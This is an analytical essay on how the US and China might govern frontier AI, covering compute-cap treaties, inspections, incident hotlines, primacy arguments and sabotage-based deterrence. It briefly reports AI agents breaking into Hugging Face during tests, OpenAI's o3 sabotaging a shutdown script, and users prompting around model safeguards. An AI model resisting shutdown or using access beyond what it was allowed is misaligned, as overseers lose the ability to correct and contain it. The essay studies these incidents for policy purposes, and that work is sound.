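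Inspectors can't enforce a limit on operations unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. It would register the chips' location, type and number, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits, since a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and would count broken chips as working until they had certified that the chips were destroyed.

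The draft treaty's most unusual part restricts research. Each year, better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds. If that continued for four years, a training run just under the treaty's ceiling could produce a model that would take 81 times as much compute to train today, or about four times what GPT-4 took. The treaty would therefore control or prohibit work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across hidden sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

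The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decided by consensus. Russia would have no seat at the start, though the council could admit it later. A technical body would run the system day to day. The council could order a challenge inspection of a state under suspicion, which would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. Since this order would also require consensus, either founding power could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for that by letting both countries verify compliance with their own intelligence services.

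Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The researchers say little about these means, but they want chips gathered at known sites partly so that other states could disable them more easily. States outside the treaty could face the same measures, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. It is hard to imagine anyone using force against the United States, China or Russia, which all have nuclear weapons. If one great power cheated, the practical penalty would probably be that the others resumed their own programmes.

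The halt would last until, among other things, alignment researchers had a record of success going back years. This could take decades.

### An inspectorate, a trade bargain and special chips

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an oversight agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would negotiate the founding agreement. Holders of large amounts of compute would report its use to their own governments and to the agency, and later the hardware would send the agency readings. The agency and its members would agree on limits on computation, which the members would then make law. The agency could lower these limits as algorithms improved. Members would get technical help, while export controls would keep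 high-end chips from countries that stayed out.

Aguirre wants to permit AI tools but prevent systems that combine high intelligence, wide generality and the ability to act on their own. A program that predicts protein shapes may be extremely good at its task, but it lacks the other two qualities and would remain legal. This distinction does more to ensure control than benign use, because software that only picks artillery targets is also a narrow tool.

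*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, relies more on trade to get governments to accept rules. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, on how well they oversee civilian AI. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones or to sell them specialised chips. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so military rivals would have to concede less than under the MIRI draft. It would also put much less pressure on a country that could make its own chips and sell to its own consumers.

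A newer proposal would build the limit into the chips. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that in October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of frontier models for about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Members of the group explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that someone training a small model on one computer might escape detection, but that going far beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. As the older chips went out of service, cheating would become harder and inspectors would have less to do.

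Special chips could separate training a model from running it, but not benign uses from harmful ones, so an army could still use an approved model to choose targets. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during tests, not training, so a cap on new training would not have stopped them. The MIRI draft has the same weakness, and the researchers accept that controlling what existing models do would require more invasive inspections.

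### Who wants a slowdown, and what they ask for

In 2026, staff and leaders of the companies building AI called for slowing it down, but most asked for much less than a treaty with inspectors.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems build better ones. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, so a person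 could sign it without thinking that governments should slow AI down now.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. Amodei had already argued for domestic regulation in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder, he called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and for a government agency able to block unsafe models.

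The scientists' London declaration is also narrower than a general limit. It calls on states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to commit to coordinated prevention. Its priorities are protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on frontier models, and improving their evaluation. The signatories included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The declaration came from the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). An earlier meeting, in Beijing in 2024, had recommended red lines for AI development, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

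Scientists with official positions in China share some of these fears. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yao helps lead the country's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, and has warned of "existential risks". His colleague Yi Zeng has signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese experts would understand the case for a limit, but much weaker evidence about whether the Chinese government would let American inspectors into its data centres.

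Two public appeals ask for firm prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, issued a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety reported on it.

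Few people in government have taken up these demands. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. The American public may be more receptive than its government. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though people who think so may not support a treaty with China.

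### Objections and replies

A limit may preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. Some Chinese observers suspect that calls for a slowdown are meant to do this. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before it published a June report that, in Fudan's reading, urged the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. The MIRI researchers expect the opposite effect from their treaty and list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. They also offer China an equal veto and continued access to chips.

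The draft treaty still has terms China would probably find hard to accept. The United States could veto any sale of chip-making equipment to China, because such sales would need the council's consensus. The research rules would also control or prohibit the work China needs to improve its own AI chips. American companies would meanwhile keep their existing models and most of the world's AI compute. A fairer version might let China catch up in chips while under inspection, but that would make it harder to win support for the treaty in Washington.

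Others object that inspection on this scale is too intrusive. Scher and colleagues reply that governments have accepted similar inspections before. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and under a 1987 missile treaty Soviet and American inspectors monitored each other's factory gates. However, the nuclear inspectors work for their own government, and the treaty's inspectors could not enter the factories they were watching. The MIRI draft would let officials from a rival power examine training code and data. It allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive military sites, but a state would be most likely to cheat there.

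The treaty would have governments track computers, watch researchers and restrict what they publish, and a government could use the same powers to control its own people. The MIRI researchers acknowledge this danger and suggest narrow legal powers, international control and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence and kept it under control, the most powerful technology in history could end up in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close. To someone who thinks it is decades away, the treaty would bring surveillance now to protect against a distant danger. The proposed safeguards would also do little in a country without independent courts.

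Finally, critics say it is too early for such a limit. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He adds that the technology to confidently verify a Chinese halt does not exist yet. He expects governments to act only after an AI incident has killed people, and wants the United States to have enforcement tools ready by then.

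Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They think chips that can reliably report their own use are probably two to five years away, and that until then inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off. But they argue that waiting makes an agreement harder to reach. Chips spread, states may build secret data centres, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to police its use as well as the training of new ones. They therefore suggest reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures like those the United States and China started to discuss in September.

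## The case for a few narrow limits and crisis channels

Many people who want restraint would settle for much less than a treaty with inspections. They expect states to keep using AI for war and espionage, but think rivals could rule out a few especially dangerous uses and warn each other when a system goes wrong. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead.

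### What makes restraint possible

Lamberth and Scharre explain the reasoning behind this view in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, an article adapted from their CNAS study. They regard a total ban on military AI as unworkable, so they ask which uses states might give up, drawing their criteria from past attempts to limit weapons.

A limit can work only if states want it. They weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers needless suffering, harm to civilians and danger to political or strategic stability. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the great powers have renounced only chemical weapons because nuclear weapons are far more useful to them. Fear of retaliation also matters. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation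 by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

The limit also has to be workable. It must be clear, governments must control their own forces well enough to keep to it, others must be able to tell whether they do, and few states should have to take part. Poor control ended one such limit in 1940. Germany and Britain had both avoided bombing each other's cities until German aircraft flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. AI agents that do things nobody ordered could end a limit in the same way.

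Limits are also hard to time. Armies give up a weapon more readily before they depend on it, but at that stage nobody knows how they will use it, so early rules often miss the real danger.

### Four possible limits

Lamberth and Scharre leave open which uses of AI would qualify. Their criteria give roughly these results for four uses that researchers and diplomats often discuss.

| Possible limit | What a state would give up | How clear the line is | Who must comply | Could others check? |
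|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on any nuclear launch | Little, unless it fears losing its leaders in a first strike | Clear for the final order, vague for the steps before it | Nine nuclear-armed states | Hardly at all |
| No autonomous weapons aimed at people | A lot | Disputed, since vehicles have people in them | Anyone who can buy armed drones | Poorly, because software is invisible from outside |
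| No AI-run attacks on critical infrastructure | A useful option in wartime | Clear for hospitals, less so for power grids that also serve armies | Many states and criminal groups | Partly: the damage shows, but often not who caused it |
| No AI help with biological weapons | Little, since all three powers have renounced such weapons | Blurred, because vaccine research uses much of the same knowledge | Every developer of a capable model | Partly, by testing released models |

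Human control of nuclear launch does well on everything except verification, which helps explain why Biden and Xi could affirm it in 2024. But it may guard against the less likely danger. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could speed up a crisis, overwhelm leaders with information and worsen their errors of judgment while people still make every decision. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from DeepSeek, tended to favour nuclear options in simulated crises. It also reports that Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026 because of a bogus intelligence report written by AI. A promise that a person will give the final order would not have stopped that report. A rule about AI in early warning and advice might have, but would be much harder to draft.

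Autonomous weapons aimed at people are the least promising candidate for a limit. Lamberth and Scharre suggest avoiding the verification problem by basing the rule on features outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. That would be easier to check, but it would deprive armies of a weapon that many of them now rely on, so the great powers would probably refuse it.

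Under a ban on AI-run attacks on infrastructure, states would have to give up sabotage they may want in wartime. Narrower limits look more promising. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control over any cyberattack with serious consequences. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, explains why nuclear systems deserve special treatment. Military networks are already entangled with nuclear command, so an intrusion into one could look like an attack on the other, and the 2022 American nuclear posture review suggests that the United States might answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. Keeping AI agents out of nuclear networks is a clear rule that few states would have to follow. But a government planning to disarm an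 enemy would want to get into those networks, so it would be giving up something useful by agreeing.

AI help with biological weapons is probably the best candidate for a limit, because the limit would mainly restrain terrorists and criminals. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, sees preventing misuse by such groups as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biology. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists recently showed AI can be used to produce new viruses, and calls for several layers of defence. After the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Each government would have to enforce such a limit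 on its own companies, and models with published weights would remain a gap.

### How an incident channel would have to work

A crisis channel requires less of states than any of these limits, because it doesn't restrict what they do. But to use it well, officials need a way to learn of incidents, a rule for when to call, staff who understand what they are reading, and a way to warn the other side without revealing secrets.

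Neither government can count on hearing about an incident. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that no American federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require them to notify regulators either. Beijing has more power over its companies, but that power is split among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of China's best specialists work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. A reporting duty would help only once a company had noticed the problem, and OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise an alarm about the Hugging Face break-in.

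Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one side calls the other. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, the break-in would have met Triolo's threshold for a call but probably not Chan's. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes a fuller test, which involves grading harm on a five-level scale and then checking whether the problem could spread across borders or do irreversible damage.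 The test also counts near misses that reveal a risk to other countries. A low threshold seems better to begin with, since calls about minor incidents would keep the line in use and give both sides practice.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly vital systems, both leaders should be told quickly. Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. In the first hours, though, the victim may not know whether it is facing an accident or an attack, and a government could describe its own attack as an accident. A warning would be more believable if it included technical details that helped the other side block the agent.

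Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with CAISI, and that China's foreign ministry run the Chinese end with the country's internet regulator. They prefer civilian hosts because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen. The channel should also be faster than the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries, which needs 48 hours' notice for a call.

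A useful warning may also reveal to a rival what an unreleased model can do, or point to a software flaw that the rival could exploit. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information. Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts about the incident, keep out intelligence and accusations, and make every warning voluntary. These rules would protect secrets, but they would also let a government choose not to send a warning at all.

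Expectations are low even among people who favour the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

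The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they communicated. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington had to give its messages to a telegraph runner and hope he delivered them without delay. The hotline agreement required each government to keep its end of the line working at all times and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it didn't require either to send any. According to War on the Rocks, the United States used the line during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misreading its actions.

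The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed the risk that a collision or mock attack could start a fight between American and Soviet warships, which shadowed each other closely. The two navies agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance, signal their manoeuvres, not simulate attacks on each other's vessels, and give notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. Officers from both sides met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, and it did not end dangerous encounters. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

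A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, and only if the other side answers. China has a poor record of answering. Karson and Koh note that American calls went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision near Hainan in 2001. Ruhl gives a more encouraging example from 2020, when American officers reportedly used the military link to assure worried Chinese commanders that no attack was coming.

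Rules of conduct work without one side having to call the other, as long as others can see the behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre therefore propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels. It could set out how close such a vessel may come to another and how it must signal before using force, while leaving each navy to write its own software. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model, according to Ruhl. Such rules have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent in a computer network, because the other side may see nothing until the agent has caused damage.

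The United States and China already hold regular military talks on safety at sea. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes adapting that format to AI. It concludes that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in subject and of practical use to both sides. In September China proposed a wider memorandum on communicating in a crisis. Before the Shenzhen summit, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that progress was slow because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover.

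### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Supporters of narrow measures often hope that these will grow. CNAS thinks each successful Cold War nuclear treaty probably made the next more likely. The hotline did grow. In 1971 the American and Soviet governments agreed to use it to report nuclear accidents, and in 1987 they set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange standardised messages around the clock. The centres took on cyber crises in 2013, and three years later Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election. A hopeful example from AI is that American and Chinese experts, in the unofficial talks described in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, agreed on human control of nuclear decisions before their governments did.

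None of this proves that the small steps caused the larger ones. The fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and the later easing of tensions could have produced both the hotline and the treaties. Some small measures have also collapsed or produced no further agreement. The Geneva talks on AI in 2024 had no second round under Biden. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that a European confidence-building agreement called for. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 after half a century of hotlines and risk centres. Small agreements probably give trained staff and tested procedures to leaders who already want to go further, but do little to persuade those who don't. Even willing leaders need capable agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without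 such agencies, leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

### Could they make things worse?

Critics worry that modest agreements replace real limits or make an arms race look responsible. Al-Sayed argues that a channel modelled on the nuclear centres is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. The nuclear centres pass on news of governments' own actions, but private firms build frontier AI. If two governments handle each accident between themselves, the developer responsible may escape blame. Lamberth and Scharre, who favour dialogue, warn against "ethics-washing", in which fine principles make improper uses of AI look respectable.

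Events in November partly supported the critics. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same appearance, he promised to keep pushing for new data centres. According to Reuters, Bessent described the understanding on military AI and added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

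The usual reply is that the alternative to a narrow agreement is no agreement. If McGuire is right about how little the relationship can bear, there was no treaty on offer for the incident channel to displace. Karson and Koh add that a channel requires little and that waiting for complete domestic reporting systems could take too long. Talks may also help a country that is determined to win the race. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argues in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks let Washington see where Chinese AI is heading and where it is weak. That gives Washington a good reason to attend, though it may make Beijing more guarded.

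The reply answers the charge that a crisis channel replaces real limits better than the charge that it gives governments cover for not regulating. A president can still point to a hotline when Congress asks why AI companies face so few rules. Al-Sayed herself does not reject the channel. She thinks that agreeing on the form of a warning could push governments to settle technical and organisational questions, and that this might lead to wider rules at home and between the two countries. Each government could start, without the other's consent, by requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents.

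## The case for keeping ahead and deterring rivals

Some strategists don't expect treaties or hotlines to protect a country from a rival's AI. Supporters of primacy want their country to stay so far ahead that no rival can threaten it. Others think a lead of that size would provoke an attack, so they want each great power to deter the others from seeking such a lead by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The two groups would give opposite advice to a country about to pull ahead.

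### Why a limit might bind only one side

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) argue for American primacy. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They say that Washington and Beijing want different world orders and that AI gives each of them more power to shape the outcome. On this view, an AI treaty cannot resolve the conflict that drives the race.

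They give two reasons why China favours arms control for AI. The first is that it intends to cheat. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. They cite as precedents the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance and Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other signatories knew about but did not punish. They add that a cheat keeps working on the forbidden weapon and learns what it can do, while the honest party falls behind in understanding it. The second reason is that China trails in large general-purpose models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

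Dodge and Hochberg also think nobody could check compliance, since the same computers can serve harmless and harmful uses. They disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the section in which they say this. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that inspections would be dangerous as well as unreliable, because the great powers spend heavily on breaking into each other's AI systems and inspections would give them new opportunities for espionage. He doubts that either the United States or China would accept any limit on the race to superintelligence while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies have similar ambitions. Ferguson invests in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, so a strict limit could cost him money.

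The argument about verification is more convincing against rules on how AI is used than against a cap on compute. Dodge and Hochberg say inspectors could not enforce ceilings on computing power, yet they want Washington to control exports of advanced chips so strictly that China cannot get them, and to extend those controls to chips already sold. A government that could track chips that closely would have part of what it needs to check a cap. They could reply that watching exports is easier than looking inside a Chinese data centre. That is true, and it is why the proposals for a cap include inspectors.

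### Washington's reasons for refusing limits

The Trump administration has mostly taken the same side. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. That May the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule on chip exports, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that David Sacks, the plan's coordinator, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. In a November 2025 executive order, the administration compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

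By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace. When a reporter asked Trump about this on 13 September, he said that America was ahead of China and should stay there, because "Whoever wins AI wins", and that critics were raising things that would never happen. The next day he said there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China, while Vance called the companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse, Common Dreams reports. Later that month Trump agreed with Xi on the incident channel but said he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

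Officials object to limits mainly because limits might end the country's lead and cost its companies money. They also suspect the motives of those who ask for limits. That suspicion is reasonable up to a point, since a rich company can more easily afford to comply with rules than a small competitor can, but it has no bearing on whether the dangers are real.

The same administration does restrict AI when it can act alone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release, as Dodge and Hochberg recount in the journal version of their article. The reported reason was that researchers at Amazon had used prompts to get around the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg object that users can do this to every leading model, so no developer could meet the standard. The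 episode suggests that the administration objects more to sharing control of AI with a rival than to controlling AI.

Dodge and Hochberg find the administration too soft on China. They complain that the Action Plan mentions China only twice. They also attribute to the 2026 National Defense Strategy the claim that "a decent peace" with Beijing is possible, and they see no substance in it. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official and a main architect of that strategy, said in December that Washington was not seeking "the strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* reports that he wants strategic stability and a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. Colby was not speaking about AI. Still, his aim is compatible with a strong China, whereas Dodge and Hochberg would deny AI capability to China and its allies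 as broadly as possible.

### What a lead buys

The best evidence for staying ahead comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, although reviewers had checked only about 198 by hand. The company gave selected defenders access first. If a hostile state had developed such a model earlier, it could have kept the flaws secret and used them for attacks. Dodge and Hochberg concede that Anthropic only delayed the spread of this capability. But a delay is useful if defenders use it to repair their software.

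A lead over rivals does not give a country comparable protection against losing control of its own AI systems. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The tests were contrived, and newer models have since overtaken o3. Dodge and Hochberg still take the results seriously enough to write that, in layman's terms, AI is developing "a mind of its own", yet they conclude that the United States should go as quickly as possible. A country well ahead could use its lead to slow down and test its models more carefully, but Dodge and Hochberg do not say how large a lead the United States would need before it did so.

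A lead in models may not amount to a lead in military power either. Ferguson considers the American AI industry the best in the world, yet he thinks the United States lost its 2026 war with Iran because it lacked large numbers of AI-guided drones. A Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, which he puts at about one-twentieth of Ukraine's production. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 million to 15 million drones in 2026. Ferguson wants the West to keep racing and catch up. But if he is right about drones, a lead of some months in frontier models will not by itself let Washington dictate terms to Beijing.

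### Deterrence through sabotage

A much larger lead might let one country dictate terms, and rivals have reason to prevent that. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, based a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this fear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the theory and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

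According to the theory, a state that alone had superintelligence might design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. An American promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The most likely route to such power is what the theory calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could close it. The developer could also lose control of the resulting system, which would alarm its allies as much as its enemies.

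Rival governments would therefore watch for a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Their intelligence agencies already have strong reason to spy on foreign laboratories, and their cyber forces to prepare attacks on data centres. If they saw a project heading for dominance, they would threaten to disrupt it and, if the threat were ignored, carry it out in increasingly severe steps. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, lists options ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

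Hendrycks and Khoja think these threats are credible because frontier projects are vulnerable. They need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains. A government that expects to lose its project has less reason to begin it, or at least has a reason to choose methods that frighten its rivals less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence would slow both sides, and treats it as a promising alternative to a race.

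### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still retaliate with devastating effect. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja explain the differences fairly clearly, calling the parallel a teaching aid and saying that the argument depends on features of AI.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) |
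|---|---|---|
| What each side must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Seek dominance through superintelligence, above all by a recursion |
| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the threatened state stands to lose | Its cities and people | Its AI project |
| How long the arrangement should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify |

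MAIM is a policy of preemption. Wildeford objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence stable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a saboteur doesn't need to retaliate reliably, or even to be known, since the project stops either way. That is true of a single act of sabotage, but an anonymous attack is a poor way to deliver a warning, and with three great powers involved, the victim might blame the wrong one.

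Hendrycks and Khoja's example of preemption was the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. About six months after they wrote, the United States was at war with Iran. The war had other causes too, and it doesn't prove that sabotage leads to war. It is still an awkward precedent, because China and Russia, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

### Red lines, visibility and escalation

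Deterrence usually depends on a red line, an act that both sides know will bring a response. A bid for superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that MAIM in its existing form fails to meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible commitment to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable line and that lines needn't be exact. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

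The comparison is weaker than it looks because a blackout is sudden and visible, while companies may hand over their research to AI gradually. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. Engineers who talk this way evidently don't think they are nearing a threshold that could provoke an attack on their data centres.

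There may also be too little time to respond. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that transparency measures could support drawing the line earlier if the shorter estimate proved right. Abecassis, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question whether governments would have the foresight to threaten sabotage. That doubt looks somewhat weaker now. According to jacquesthibs, in November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The warning did not call for a slowdown, and it concerned loss of control more than American dominance.

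Other critics, as Hendrycks and Khoja summarise them, worry about poor information. Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues fear that a government would attack too early because of bad intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold fears that a sudden advance would catch governments off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race itself. They expect states to be tempted by sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and think that agreed steps of escalation would make it less chaotic. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. This defence is fair if governments already think in these terms, but if they do not, a theory that describes superintelligence projects as close to an act of war could help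 persuade them to.

Rehman and his colleagues also ask why the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the policy would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

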